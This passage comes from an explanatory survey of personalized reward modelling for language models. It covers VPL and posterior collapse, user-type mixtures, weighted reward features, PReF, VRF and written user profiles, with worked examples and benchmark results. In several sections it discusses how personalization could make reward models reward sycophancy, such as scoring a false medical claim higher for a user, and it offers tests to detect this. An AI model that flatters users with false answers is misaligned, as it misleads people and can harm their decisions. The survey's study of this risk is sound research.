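Suppose one user's scores for three answers are 50, 0 and −50, and another's are 1, 0 and −1. Comparing each answer with the other two rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, giving 1, 0.5 and 0 for the first user and 0.81, 0.5 and 0.19 for the second. If the comparison set is the same for every draft, rescaling doesn't change a user's ranking of the drafts, so best-of-n doesn't need it. Rescaling generally worked better than the alternatives Poddar and colleagues tried in simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze to a user's preferred goal, but they did not test it on language.

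### Choosing the most informative questions

A new user has to judge some pairs before VPL can infer anything, and some pairs are far more useful than others. For example, if half of all users like short answers and half like long ones, and each chooses accordingly nine times in ten, one choice between a short and a long answer lets the system identify the user's type with 90% confidence. Two matching choices raise that to 99%. A pair on which everyone agrees leaves the confidence at 50%.

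VPL chooses the questions whose answers would give the most information about the latent, a criterion called maximising mutual information. It samples many sets of two to eight pairs, runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set (256 patterns for eight pairs), and keeps the set whose answer patterns lead to the most distinct conclusions. The developer does this once and can then give every new user the same questionnaire. In the simulated tasks, matching the performance of random questions took at most half as many chosen ones.

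This procedure favours pairs on which users disagree, whatever the reason. If the pool contains pairs about vaccines and users are split on vaccines, the procedure will rank those pairs highly. A questionnaire about style, like a dataset about style, therefore needs to be restricted to pairs in which both responses make the same claims.

### Results in 2024

Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with a single reward model and with distributional preference learning on UltraFeedback-P, which has helpfulness and honesty users. Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a spread of scores for each answer but not which user would give which score. The figures are the share of unseen choices each method predicted correctly.

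| Reward model | Two users, GPT-2 | Two users, Llama-2-7B | Four users, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.8% | 47.2% | 53.5% |
| Distributional preference learning | 49.6% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 74.8% | 76.4% | 61.5% |

VPL's lead of 25 to 29 points shows that it can tell two types of simulated user apart. Because those two users disagree on every pair, the lead is weak evidence of the gain for ordinary users, who agree about many answers. With four users, who sometimes agree, the lead fell to 8 points. The Llama figures come from a single training run, and both language models are now several generations old.

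Other tests suggest that VPL does little harm where it can't help. When Poddar and colleagues trained on only one user's choices, VPL predicted 77.2% of them correctly and a standard model 77.0%. Reversing a quarter of the choices in the users' histories made VPL less accurate, but it still beat the alternatives. With half of them reversed, the histories contained no information, and VPL did about as well as a single model.

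These experiments measured only whether the reward model predicted choices. Poddar and colleagues didn't train a language assistant on the personalized scores or use them to choose between drafts. The histories also came from a fixed pool of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama, so they resemble answers to a questionnaire more than choices people make in ordinary conversations. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares VPL with a simpler design in which users differ only in how they weight shared scoring functions.

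### Posterior collapse

VPL can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained it on newer Llama 3 models and found that the encoder often produced the same distribution for every user. Researchers who work on variational autoencoders call this posterior collapse, because the distribution that the encoder infers from the data is called the posterior. The decoder then scores answers from the text alone, so the model accepts a user's preference history but gives an answer the same score for every user.

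The objective itself can encourage collapse. In the example of people who choose short or long answers nine times in ten, the average penalty per pair is 0.69 for a model with no information about the user and 0.33 for a model given her type. Information about the user therefore lowers the penalty by at most 0.37, while the latent in the example had a divergence of 0.92. If β were 1 and each latent were used to predict only one pair, as in VPL's training procedure, the model would do better on the objective by ignoring the user.

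But the divergence penalty can't be the whole cause, because Kim and Kim used values of β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003 and still saw collapse. They point to two other factors. People's choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress into one vector, so early in training the latent is mostly noise and the decoder learns to ignore it. The decoder also receives the complete prompt and answer, which is enough to predict many choices. Once the decoder ignores the latent, encoding information about the user doesn't improve predictions, and even a tiny divergence penalty pushes the encoder's output towards the prior.

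To diagnose the problem, Kim and Kim created an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair of the history. Someone who always picked the short answer becomes someone who always picked the long one. If the encoder returns the same distribution for both, it isn't using the choices. They tested this on Pets, a toy dataset in which some users prefer dogs and others prefer cats. In the run that collapsed, the distributions for the real and the opposite user became identical. In a healthy run, the means had roughly equal size and opposite signs, while the variances stayed the same, which makes sense because the two histories show opposite preferences but contain the same amount of evidence.

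Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), builds this mirror pattern into training in two ways and changes how the decoder uses the latent. The first addition is a penalty based on the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for two that point in opposite directions:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the means and the logarithms of the variances for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the opposite user, and η is a small weight. The penalty is zero when the means are exactly opposed and the variances match, and at least ½ when the means point in the same general direction.

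SPL then passes the latent through a flow, a series of reversible transformations that can bend a bell curve into a distribution with several peaks. It splits the encoder's information about the user into a part that changes sign when the choices are swapped and a part that stays the same. SPL uses only the first part to shift the latent and only the second to stretch it. It also uses the latent to rescale and shift the numbers that represent an answer, whereas VPL attaches the latent to them. Kim and Kim intend this to give the latent more influence when it holds a clearer signal.

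| Correct predictions on UltraFeedback-P | Single reward model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two user types, Llama-3.2-3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two user types, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four user types, Llama-3.2-3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four user types, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

SPL gained about 5 points with four user types but only about 1 point with two. These results aren't comparable with Poddar and colleagues'. With two user types, a single reward model gets 62% in Kim and Kim's tests but got about 50% in Poddar and colleagues' 2024 tests, so the two groups can't have used equivalent data. Kim and Kim's training set is also much larger, with 55,636 examples for two user types.

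Kim and Kim measured collapse by the share of active units, meaning the latent's numbers that vary noticeably between users. With four user types, VPL had no active units at any setting of β, while SPL had 77% to 96%. With two user types, VPL had about 90% active units at the middle setting but still predicted choices no better than a single reward model. Active units can rule out complete collapse, but a latent can evidently vary between users without containing anything useful about their preferences, so a developer also needs to check that it improves predictions.

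The parts of the remedy overlap. Removing the cosine penalty reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points on the larger model with four user types, but by 3 points on the smaller one. SPL's accuracy fell by only about 0.2 points when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices. It did less well with short histories. Given two to four pairs per user instead of the usual eight, it predicted 58.1% of choices correctly, compared with 56.9% for a single reward model. Many real users would probably provide no more than four pairs.

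### What the latent vector doesn't reveal

The fact that a user latent works isn't enough to determine what it has learned about the user. The likelihood term uses only the answers and which one the user chose, and the divergence term measures how far the latent is from the prior. Neither term distinguishes a preference for a gentle tone from a preference for being told one is right, so training doesn't push the two into separate parts of the latent.

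Suppose a latent has two numbers, one for brevity and one for agreement. A developer could replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, and change the decoder to reverse the operation. All scores would stay the same, and so would the divergence if the encoder's variance was equal for both numbers. But each new number would mix brevity with agreement, so reducing either one would change both traits. When the variances differ, the divergence is lower for some arrangements than for others, but this depends on how precisely the histories determine each number, not on what the number means.

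Poddar and colleagues plotted the latents for the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P and found a separate cluster for each user. They could label the clusters "helpfulness" and "honesty" because they had created the users. With real people, a developer would see unlabeled clusters, one of which might consist of people who readily accept a less honest answer.

*VISTA* (2026) uses the same method to learn people's opinions deliberately. It infers a latent for each person's values from a few of their survey answers, then uses that latent to predict their other answers. It borrows the idea of opposite users from Kim and Kim to prevent collapse. It also refines each person's latent for 100 steps against that person's answers, since a shared encoder may describe some people poorly.

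The swap test does not separate style from opinion either. If the woman with a cold has always picked short answers that agreed with her, her fictitious opposite has always picked long answers that disagreed. The encoder's mean should change sign whether the encoder has learned about length, agreement or a mixture of the two. Poddar and colleagues mention sycophancy as a risk of this kind of personalization.

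A developer can learn more from the reward model's scores than from the latent vector. Holding a user's latent fixed, the developer can compare the scores of a short and a long answer that make the same claims, and then of a true and a false answer in the same style. If the woman's history consists entirely of choices between differently worded versions of the same claims, her latent should affect the first comparison but leave the second as it would be for a user with no history. If it narrows the gap in score between "antibiotics don't work on colds" and "antibiotics will clear this up", a preference learned from style is affecting how the model scores factual claims.

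## Mixtures of user types and weighted reward features

VPL's user latent has hundreds of numbers, none with a fixed meaning. Two other designs describe a user more simply. A mixture reward model assumes a few types of user and has a separate reward model for each. A model with reward features scores every answer with the same set of functions but weights them differently for each user. Both should be easier to inspect than a latent vector, which matters because a developer has to find a taste for agreement before they can keep it out of someone's reward.

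### Types of user

A mixture reward model has K types. Type k has its own reward r_k and a prior probability π_k, the share of users who belong to it. If the system knows nothing about a user, the probability that she prefers answer y to answer y′ is an average over the types:

P(y over y′) = π₁ sigmoid(r₁(y) − r₁(y′)) + … + π_K sigmoid(r_K(y) − r_K(y′))

Each choice a user makes changes the probability that she belongs to each type. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's probability by the chance that a user of that type would have made the same choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

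Suppose that type A users pick the concise answer 80% of the time, type B users pick it 20% of the time, and half of all users belong to each type. A new user picks the concise answer three times in a row. A type A user would do this with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a type B user with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the probability that she is type A is 0.512/0.520, or about 98%. The predicted probability that she will pick the concise answer next time rises from 50% to 79%. Each concise choice multiplies the odds on type A by four, and each long choice divides them by four, so someone who picks two concise answers and one long one is type A with probability 80%.

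### Fitting the types

In practice a developer knows neither the types' rewards nor which users belong to which type. The usual solution is expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current rewards to compute the probability that each user belongs to each type. The second refits each type's reward to all users' preference pairs, weighting each user's pairs by the probability that the user belongs to that type.

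For example, suppose three users each judge five pairs and pick the concise answer five times, four times and once, respectively. Starting from the rates and priors above, the algorithm calculates that their probabilities of being type A are 99.9%, 98.5% and 1.5%. Refitting raises type A's rate of concise choices from 80% to 90%, type B's from 20% to 21%, and type A's share of users from a half to two-thirds. Another round changes each figure by less than one percentage point, so the algorithm can stop.

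EM's result depends on the starting guess. If both types start with the same reward, users' choices cannot distinguish them, so every refit gives them identical rewards again. Developers therefore usually run EM from several starting points and keep the best fit.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assign each user entirely to one type, which they call a cluster. They look for the K rewards that maximise

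sum over users u of [ the largest, over clusters k, of the log-probability of u's choices under r_k ]

so each user counts only towards the cluster that best explains her choices. They then train one assistant per cluster.

Park and colleagues prove a bound on how far these assistants fall short of the best assistant for each user. The bound shows a trade-off in choosing K, the number of clusters. Using more clusters makes each reward estimate less precise, while using fewer groups together people whose choices differ more, so a shared reward fits them less well. The best K therefore depends on how much users differ and how many pairs each has judged.

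They tested two clusters on Reddit TL;DR, using 5,373 training pairs from each of the five judges who had compared the most summaries. On Llama 3 8B, the clustered rewards predicted the judges' choices significantly better than a single reward model. Having thousands of pairs per judge makes this a favourable test, but the five mostly agree with one another, which leaves little to gain from clustering.

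Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, learn an embedding for each judge, group judges with similar embeddings, and train a reward model for each group. With 21 TL;DR judges in two groups, the group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

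The groups may not be real. Using embeddings of eight numbers per judge, Shashidhar and colleagues point out five pairs of judges whose similarity is at least 0.75 or at most −0.75, on a scale from −1 to 1. But random embeddings of that length would produce about four such pairs among the 210 that 21 judges can form. With 16 numbers per judge, the highest similarity they noted fell to 0.45. They describe the work as preliminary.

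### Shared features with personal weights

The alternative is to score each answer on several features and let users differ in how much each feature counts:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁(u) φ₁(x, y) + … + w_d(u) φ_d(x, y)

Here φ is a list of d scoring functions that all users share, and w_u is user u's list of weights. Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. A short, cool answer scores (1, 0) and a long, warm one (0, 1). For a user with weights (2, 0.5), the answers have rewards of 2 and 0.5, and by the Bradley-Terry formula the user picks the short answer 82% of the time. For a user with weights (−1, 1), the rewards are −1 and 1, and the user picks the short answer 12% of the time.

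PersonalLLM simulates users whose rewards are weighted sums of ten existing reward models, which serve as the features. The methods below instead learn the features from people's choices. User types are a special case in which feature k is the reward of type k, and a member of that type has a weight of 1 on it and 0 on the rest.

The main advantage is that users share the features, which account for most of the numbers to be learned. Park and colleagues, who propose this design alongside clustering, start from the numbers that a pretrained language model uses to represent an answer and learn a function that compresses them into a few features. Suppose the language model uses 4,096 numbers, the compression is a simple matrix, and there are 1,500 users, as in PRISM. Fitting a separate set of 4,096 weights for each user means estimating about 6.1 million numbers. Eight shared features reduce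 the total to about 45,000, with 4,096 × 8 for the features and 1,500 × 8 for the users' weights. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only eight weights.

Their bound on the resulting error has two main terms. The error in the features shrinks as the total number of pairs from all users grows, while the error in a user's weights shrinks only as that user judges more pairs. The bound also assumes that users' tastes vary in every direction the features cover. If almost nobody in the training data cared about warmth, even a large dataset would reveal little about how to score it, and a later user who did care would get poor predictions.

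### More raters or more pairs

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, researchers at Google DeepMind analyse how many people a developer needs. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs. For a fixed reward model, the gap between its average penalty on those pairs and its average penalty on all users and pairs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(1/3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18 g m (V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

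The researchers rescale the penalty to lie between 0 and 1. V_within is how much the penalty varies across pairs for the same rater, averaged over raters, and V_between is how much the average penalty varies from rater to rater.

Judging more pairs per rater reduces only the V_within term. Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. If 100 raters judge 100 pairs each, the bound is 0.043, and even infinitely many pairs per rater would lower it only to 0.042. If 10,000 raters judge one pair each, the total number of pairs is the same but the bound is 0.006. So for a fixed total number of pairs, the bound is lowest with as many raters as possible.

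This advice has a limit because a single choice reveals almost nothing about a rater's own weights, and without those weights the model can't learn which features distinguish people. The bound also grows when the developer chooses the reward model for its fit to the data, by an amount that depends on how flexible the class of models is. If all users have the same preferences, distinguishing between them doesn't improve the model and generally requires more data.

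The DeepMind researchers tested the linear design with simulated users. They computed 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user liked or disliked each property, which makes 8,192 possible users. The researchers did not give the reward model these properties, so it had to learn its own features from choices on about 61,000 pairs of answers.

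They then measured how well the model predicted the choices of 500 new users. With ten example choices from each user and 32 learned features, it was right about 70% of the time. Thirty examples were enough for it to adapt well, and with at least 32 features its accuracy barely fell as users' tastes became more diverse. The simulation adds its 13 tastes together, as the model assumes, so real tastes may be harder to learn.

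One comparison in the same experiment shows why training needs to distinguish between raters. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices, without identifying who made them, and then adapted its final layer to each new user's ten choices. The adapted model did no better than the unadapted one. Its features had been trained to predict what people choose on average, and apparently did not capture how people differ.

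Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the ten choices in a prompt. A version of Park and colleagues' non-linear design also did poorly, probably because it had too many parameters to fit from ten examples. But Park and colleagues' procedure for new users fits only the weights, so that comparison may understate how well their design works.

The researchers also treated existing reward models as users, since those models reflect the preferences of groups of real people. They trained on all but one and adapted to the remaining one with 50 examples. They removed pairs with little disagreement, and on the rest, reward features matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases.

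### PReF and choosing the next question

Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF) uses the same linear form and also chooses which questions to ask a new user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) starts with a table of users' choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Training has to find the weights and the features together, which is unstable because the score depends on their product and many combinations fit about equally well.

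PReF therefore starts with singular value decomposition, which approximates a table as the sum of a few simple patterns, each pairing a list of users' leanings with a list of scores. It then refines this approximation by minimizing the Bradley-Terry penalty and a second penalty on large weights. Without the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs.

The method needs several users to judge the same pairs, which is rare in PRISM. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore added synthetic choices, 50 for each prompt, made by language models that played the participants. Their other dataset, Attributes, is also synthetic. It has 84 users, each with two traits from seven opposing pairs, such as a preference for long or short answers.

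For a new user, PReF freezes the features and looks for the pair of answers whose outcome it can predict least reliably. Let d be the difference between the two answers' features. The uncertainty about the pair is proportional to

√( dᵀ H⁻¹ d ), where H = βI + the sum over past questions of p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here p is the predicted probability of one of the two choices in a past question, I is the identity matrix, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H measures how much the user's past choices reveal in each direction.

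Suppose the two features are again brevity and warmth, and β is 0.1. The user has judged four pairs that differed by 1 in brevity and not at all in warmth, and picked the short answer twice. The predicted probability is then 0.5 each time, so H is 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1 for brevity and 0.1 for warmth. The uncertainty is √(1/1.1), or about 1, for another pair that differs by 1 in brevity, and √(1/0.1), or about 3.2, for a pair that differs by 1 in warmth. PReF therefore next shows the user a pair that differs in warmth. It can steer a language model to write one answer that scores high on warmth and another that scores low, so it doesn't have to search a fixed list for such a pair.

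Questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy after 15 answers as random questions did after more than 40. With 10 answers from each new user in Attributes, PReF's personalized responses beat the unpersonalized model's 83% of the time, and VPL's beat them 80% of the time. With 20 answers, PReF reached 85% and VPL stayed at 80%. The paper calls these figures win rates in one place and a measure of prediction accuracy in another. In a small study with human volunteers, PReF's responses won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's.

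More features can describe a user more precisely, but estimating their weights requires more answers from that user. With 40 answers per user on the extended PRISM data, Shenfeld and colleagues found little gain beyond six features.

### Uncertainty about the weights

PReF uses uncertainty to choose questions, but its final estimate is a single list of weights, no matter how many of the user's choices it is based on. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represents each user as a bell curve in a space of preferences. The centre of the curve is the best estimate of the user's taste, and the width shows how uncertain that estimate is.

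Like VPL, VRF uses a network to process the user's history, but it turns each choice into its own bell curve and combines the curves, giving more weight to those with smaller variance. If one choice gives an estimate of 1 for the user with a variance of 1, and another gives 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 0.8 with a variance of 0.8.

The same space contains a fixed number of shared bases, which are also bell curves, each paired with one reward feature. VRF measures the distance from the user's curve to each basis and converts the distances into positive weights that add up to 1, giving the nearest basis the most weight. This resembles a mixture of user types in which a person can belong partly to several. Because no weight can be negative, VRF can represent a user who dislikes short answers only if some basis favours long ones.

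VRF also reduces its confidence when the bases disagree. If m is the weighted average of the gaps between two answers' scores across the bases, and v is the variance of those gaps, the predicted probability is

sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

where π is the number 3.14…. Suppose a user's weight is split evenly between a basis that favours the first answer by 3 and one that favours the second by 1. The average gap is 1 and the variance is 4, so the prediction is 65%. The usual formula would give 73%.

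This measure of uncertainty is indirect. The formula depends on how the weights are spread, so it treats someone who likes two styles equally the same as someone the system has too little data on. The width of the user's own curve affects the weights only if the bases differ in width, because otherwise it would add the same amount to every distance and cancel out.

The researchers compared the methods on three datasets. The table shows the share of choices each method predicted correctly on PersonalLLM, in the setting where the simulated users differ most.

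| Reward model | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF does well for users it was trained on but falls behind the single model for new ones, which suggests that its features fitted the training users too closely. VPL does worse than the single model for both groups. On PRISM, whose choices come from real people, the gain from personalization is small. VRF predicts 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a single model.

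In most tests, VRF's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than the single model's did. On PRISM, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for VRF and 8 for the single model. On the larger of two TL;DR samples, VRF's gap was slightly wider than the single model's.

### Where types and weights go wrong

User types need little data about each user, because the system only has to pick which of a few known descriptions fits. In the example above, three choices were enough. But each type describes a whole person, so the number of types needed multiplies with each independent taste. Covering every user in DeepMind's simulation would take 8,192 types, while 13 weights can describe any of those users exactly.

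A model with too few types can also assign a user to one type with near certainty and still predict her choices badly. Suppose a user picks the concise answer 65% of the time, and the model has only the 80% and 20% types. After 40 choices, 26 of them concise, the odds in favour of type A are about 17 million to one. The model then predicts she will pick the concise answer 80% of the time, and more data won't correct the error.

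Types also include every other preference their members share, so they can lead directly to spillover. Suppose that 40% of type A users and 10% of type B users would choose an answer claiming that antibiotics cure colds over one denying it. The model predicts a 25% chance that a new user will choose the false answer. After she picks three concise answers, it predicts 40%, although none of her choices involved medicine. This prediction may be statistically correct, but it would be a bad reason to give her the false answer.

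Weights avoid this if brevity and belief are separate features, because her weight on brevity then doesn't affect how the model scores the claim. But this approach assumes that a user's taste is a sum over features. With a single feature for length, the model would score an empty answer highest for a user who likes short ones, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with summaries. Adding features can fix this. If a user's ideal length is L words, her score for an answer might be −(length − L)². This equals 2L × length − length², minus a constant that is the same for all answers, so two features, length and its square, can represent any ideal length. To learn both features, the model needs training data from people with different ideal lengths.

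### Reading and naming the features

A developer could limit personalization to style by restricting a user's weights to style features, but would first have to identify those features, because learned features have no labels. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name each of PReF's dimensions by comparing its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to the traits the researchers had given their simulated users. That is encouraging, but as with VPL's clusters, the researchers could check the names only because they had designed the users.

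Like the numbers in VPL's latent, the features can also be mixed without changing any score. PReF's penalty on large weights limits this mixing but still allows rotations, which don't change the length of any user's weight vector. Park and colleagues likewise assume only that data can determine the features up to a rotation. VRF adds a penalty that keeps its bases apart, and removing it lowered accuracy by about 3.6 points on both PersonalLLM and PRISM. But even bases that are far apart can each combine several tastes.

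A feature's name can also leave out part of what the feature measures. Suppose a feature's score is 0.9 × brevity + 0.4 × agreement with the user. If the highest-scoring answers are mostly short, a language model would probably name the feature "conciseness". A user who has only shown a preference for short answers might get a weight of 2 on it. A short false answer that agrees with her (brevity 1, agreement 1) then scores 2.6 and an equally short correction (brevity 1, agreement 0) scores 1.8, so the reward model predicts that she will choose the false one 69% of the time. A developer who kept this feature because of its name would also be rewarding agreement.

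A safer check, as with VPL, is to compare two answers that have the same style but make different claims. With weighted features, the score is a weighted sum, so if both answers have the same feature values, no choice of weights can make a user's reward favor either claim. A developer can therefore test the features once for all users, whereas a VPL decoder could respond differently to every latent. With a mixture, the developer can test each type's reward in the same way, but a type that fails is harder to repair because its taste in style and its taste for agreement are parts of the same reward.

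The DeepMind researchers point out that a developer could add hand-made features with known meanings to the learned ones, for agreed standards such as safety or factuality. Adding one doesn't remove agreement with the user from the learned features, though, and a user's own choices could still give the factuality feature a low or even negative weight.

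## Written user profiles and fast adaptation to new users

Readers can't interpret a VPL latent or a PReF weight until a developer works out what it measures. Researchers can instead describe the user in words, such as "likes short, direct answers", and give the description to a language model judge, which predicts which of two answers to a prompt the user would choose. Many users can't easily describe their own taste, so researchers have language models write the description from the user's past choices.

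### SynthesizeMe

A user's choice between answers doesn't show why they made it. Someone with a cold who picks a two-line answer may like brevity or may not want medical detail. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* calls this problem preference attribution, and its method proposes explanations and tests them against the user's other choices.

A language model reads one of the user's past prompts and the two answers the user chose between, explains which answer the user might prefer and why, and then predicts the choice. If the prediction is wrong, the program discards the explanation. It runs this process ten times, each on a random subset of the user's answer pairs, tests the remaining explanations from each run on other pairs from the same user, and keeps the set that best predicts the user's choices.

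A language model uses these explanations to write a persona, a short description of the user. The program then repeats the guessing ten more times using the persona, and selects the past choices that are most useful as examples. The persona and examples form a prompt for a judge or a reward model.

The testing step is weak for users with short histories. If the program holds back two pairs, a set of explanations that predicts no better than chance will still get both right a quarter of the time. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets both right is 94%.

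The researchers evaluated the method on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only users with at least five pairs, and only pairs on which five language-model judges tended to disagree. With no information about the user, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 56.7% of choices correctly on Chatbot Arena and 54.4% on PRISM. With the persona and examples, it reached 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and 57.0% on PRISM.

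Most of the improvement seems to have come from the examples. On their own they gave 62.0% and 57.8%, while the persona alone gave 53.7% and 53.8%, slightly worse than no information. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, did improve with a persona alone, from 53.7% to 59.2% on Chatbot Arena, when it used persona-writing instructions that the researchers had tuned with the larger model. The margins of error on Chatbot Arena are about 4 points either way.

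A standard reward model trained on thousands of other people's choices from the same datasets beat all of these judges, scoring 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding SynthesizeMe's prompts raised its scores to 72.2% and 64.0%, a gain within the margin of error.

PRISM participants also wrote down at the start what they wanted from an AI model, so the personas can be checked against those statements. GPT-4o mini judged that 56% of the personas written by the 70B model strongly matched the participant's statement. But it also found a strong match for 46% to 47% of personas paired with a random participant, so much of the personas' content would apparently fit many people.

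### PLUS

SynthesizeMe tests its explanations but doesn't train the model that writes them. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), which does train its summarizer. The summarizer writes a text about the user, and a reward model uses the text to predict the user's choices. Reinforcement learning then makes the summarizer more likely to write summaries that lead to correct predictions.

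An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), rewards a summary when a frozen language model can use it to predict a person's next activity. PLUS instead trains the summarizer and the reward model together, so that each adapts to the other. Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved accuracy by 11–77% over a standard Bradley-Terry model. When they gave the summaries to GPT-4o, its answers beat its default ones in 72% of comparisons.

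Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, where they ran PLUS on three datasets of simulated users. With four past choices per user, PLUS beat a single reward model by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. The smaller gains may be partly due to the small language models they used, which had about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

Like the training of the offsets in Personalized RLHF, this training rewards anything that predicts a user's choices, so it pushes the summarizer to record her mistaken beliefs as well as her taste for short answers.

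### P-GenRM

A fixed description of a user can't capture tastes that depend on the situation, such as wanting brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. The reward model in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes a new profile for each question. It reads three of the user's past choices, describes the user in the current situation, lists weighted criteria, and rates each answer against them. A program then extracts the scores from the text.

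For one PRISM participant who asked for music recommendations, the written criteria gave helpfulness a weight of 30 out of 100, factuality 20 and fluency 15. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, the weight on factuality rose to 25 and the criteria now included openness to philosophical discussion.

Such a list makes it easy to see how much factuality counts, but also that high ratings for other qualities can make up for a false answer. If factuality has 20% of the weight, a false answer rated 2 for factuality and 9 for everything else scores 7.6, the same as a correct answer rated 10 for factuality and 7 for everything else.

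Training has three stages. The model first learns from worked evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning then gives it one point for scoring the chosen answer higher and up to half a point for covering what the user had said they wanted, as judged by another language model. The last stage adds more and more difficult pairs and rewards only correct predictions. Users' stated wishes help train the model, but it doesn't need them afterwards.

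On the same two datasets, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B predicted 72.7% of Chatbot Arena choices and 65.3% of PRISM choices correctly, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a single reward model. Its accuracy depends on having three past choices. On Chatbot Arena, it was 59.8% with one choice and 64.6% with two, both below the single model, and a fourth choice didn't raise it further.

Because P-GenRM's reasoning varies from run to run, Zhang and colleagues also averaged its scores over 16 runs and added the average score it gave on behalf of eight similar users. Accuracy rose to 75.9% and 68.1%, while the time to process the Chatbot Arena test set rose from 14 to 23 minutes. Averaging 32 runs for the user alone did almost as well, at 75.6% and 67.7%. The user-only method is useful because the combined score gives similar users as much weight as the user herself, so any misconception they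 share would count too.

### How much a profile tells a judge

Before building P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues tested what kinds of information help a judge. They gave o3 a 15% sample of PRISM and different facts about each participant, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Information about the participant | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
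| Demographics, such as age and religion | 63.3% |
| Ratings of how much qualities such as fluency matter | 63.6% |
| Persona that o3 inferred | 64.0% |
| Instructions the participant wrote for an AI model | 64.2% |
| Persona, instructions and ratings together | 66.2% |

The inferred persona adds 1.6 percentage points to the judge's accuracy, so nearly all of that accuracy comes from the prompt and the answers. Personalization may not be able to improve predictions much on PRISM's pairs, or the personas may be too vague to help. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but the last row suggests that o3 missed some of what participants could tell it directly.

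The gain is larger on pairs that are harder to predict. On the filtered PRISM pairs, o3 predicted 56.3% correctly without information about the user, 58.5% with SynthesizeMe's prompts and 63.9% with the prompt that Zhang and colleagues designed. That prompt's template includes the participant's stated wishes and ratings as well as past choices.

As with UltraFeedback-P, foreseeing that someone will choose a false answer counts as a success in all of these figures.

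### Meta Reward Modeling

A judge has to process the profile, and often the past choices too, each time it compares answers. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), from *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead stores a user's taste as two numbers. It scores an answer as a sum of two shared functions weighted by those numbers, much as PReF does, but it is trained specifically to adapt quickly.

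Every user starts from the same weights, w₀. A new user's choices then change the weights by one step of gradient descent, which moves them in the direction that most reduces the Bradley-Terry penalty. For a single pair the step is

w = w₀ + α (1 − p) d

where d is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers, p is the probability the model gave to the user's choice, and α is the size of the step. Suppose the features are brevity and warmth, the starting weights are (0.5, 0.5) and α is 1. A user picks a short, cool answer (1, 0) over a long, warm one (0, 1). The model had predicted 50%, so the weights move to (1, 0), and it now predicts that the user will pick the short answer 73% of the time.

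Training simulates this step for each training user. The program adapts the weights on a tenth of the user's pairs and measures the penalty on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the two shared functions to lower the penalty after adaptation. Users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly count more, so that the majority doesn't determine the starting point alone.

On PRISM, with about half of each participant's pairs available for adaptation, MRM predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a single reward model. Part of that gain comes from a newer pretrained model, since MRM reached 64.9% with the older one that most of the other methods used. Adapting to a user takes little computation, and the developer can store the two weights and reuse them, although training MRM takes more computation than training an ordinary reward model.

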